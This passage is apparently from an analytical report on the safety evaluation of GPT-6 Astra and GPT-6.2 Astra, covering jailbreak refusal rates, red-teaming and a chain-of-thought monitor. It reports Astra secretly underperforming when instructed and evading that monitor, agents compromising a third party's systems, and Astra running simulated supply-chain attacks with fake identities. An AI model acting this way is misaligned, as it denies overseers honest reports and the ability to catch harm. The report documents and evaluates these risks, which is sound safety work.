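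The framework requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are fairly thin evidence of that. In Irregular's tests, which covered more targets, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different standards for "hardened". With evidence this close to the threshold, OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher rating, which requires stricter safeguards.

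OpenAI continued some development while it worked on those safeguards. It had paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after agents running a cyber test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, and Astra wasn't involved in it. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run after putting new security requirements in place. It announced the Critical rating four days later.

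### Astra's safeguards and OpenAI's reasons for release

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It cited stronger refusals, limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities, better alignment, and a new monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Published tests allow a rough comparison with the two previous models:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
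|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biological jailbreak prompts refused | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Success in Irregular's long attack scenarios | 26% | 27% | 59% |
| Success in Irregular's evasion tests | 54% | 51% | 52% |

The refusal scores are for the models without the monitors. They overstate the improvement, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. An attacker who adapts to Astra might do better. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation.

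Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. It refuses fewer from verified defenders who use Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. This gap makes it important to vet users and protect their accounts.

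The four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, with feedback from different stages of the safeguards. OpenAI reported that they found no jailbreak that both bypassed the policy and preserved enough of the model's ability to meet its criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company made changes to block them.

The card's account of the safeguards doesn't mention any attempt by UK AISI to break them. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, so if it had tried and failed to find one in Astra, that would have been particularly good evidence that the safeguards were strong. OpenAI published less government evidence about the safeguards of its first Critical model than about those of a High one. Astra may well be harder to jailbreak, but the public again has to rely on OpenAI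 and the teams that work with it for evidence of that.

The evidence for better alignment has similar limits. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a note to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Astra soon failed in UK AISI's simulations, where it created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026).

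### A monitor that Astra could evade

OpenAI's new monitor reads Astra's chain of thought and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. It runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also doesn't cover every way developers can connect to Astra, and for some API requests it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

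A monitor of this kind works best when a model's reasoning is open and complete. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide it, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

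UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In April, OpenAI had been reassured by GPT-5.5's score of 0.2% on a similar test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5's score was for very long reasoning and UK AISI found that Astra's control also declined as its reasoning got longer. UK AISI also found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol.

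These results show that Astra can hide things when instructed to, not that it does so on its own initiative. It also didn't always succeed. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a difficult maths problem while programming, a monitor with full access always detected it. Simple deception is therefore the more immediate worry, because it needs little written reasoning. OpenAI responded that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its chain of thought.

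### GPT-6.2 Astra and UK AISI's hardest network

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, again with a Critical cyber rating. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with no planted route to compromise.

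The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra still solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

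If the true success rate were below about 74%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would be less than 2.5%. GPT-5.5 succeeded once in ten attempts in April, on an easier network. The new results are better evidence of Critical ability than OpenAI had from any earlier model's attacks on whole networks. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

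An attack on a real company would still be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in only about half of Irregular's evasion tests, no better than GPT-5.5, so an alert defender might have made a real difference. UK AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so its results show how much those safeguards have to prevent but not whether they can prevent it.

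SecureBio, an outside tester, checked GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the automatic biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA-order screening. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the updated model refused every request in the same test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards had lacked a completed retest of this kind in April.
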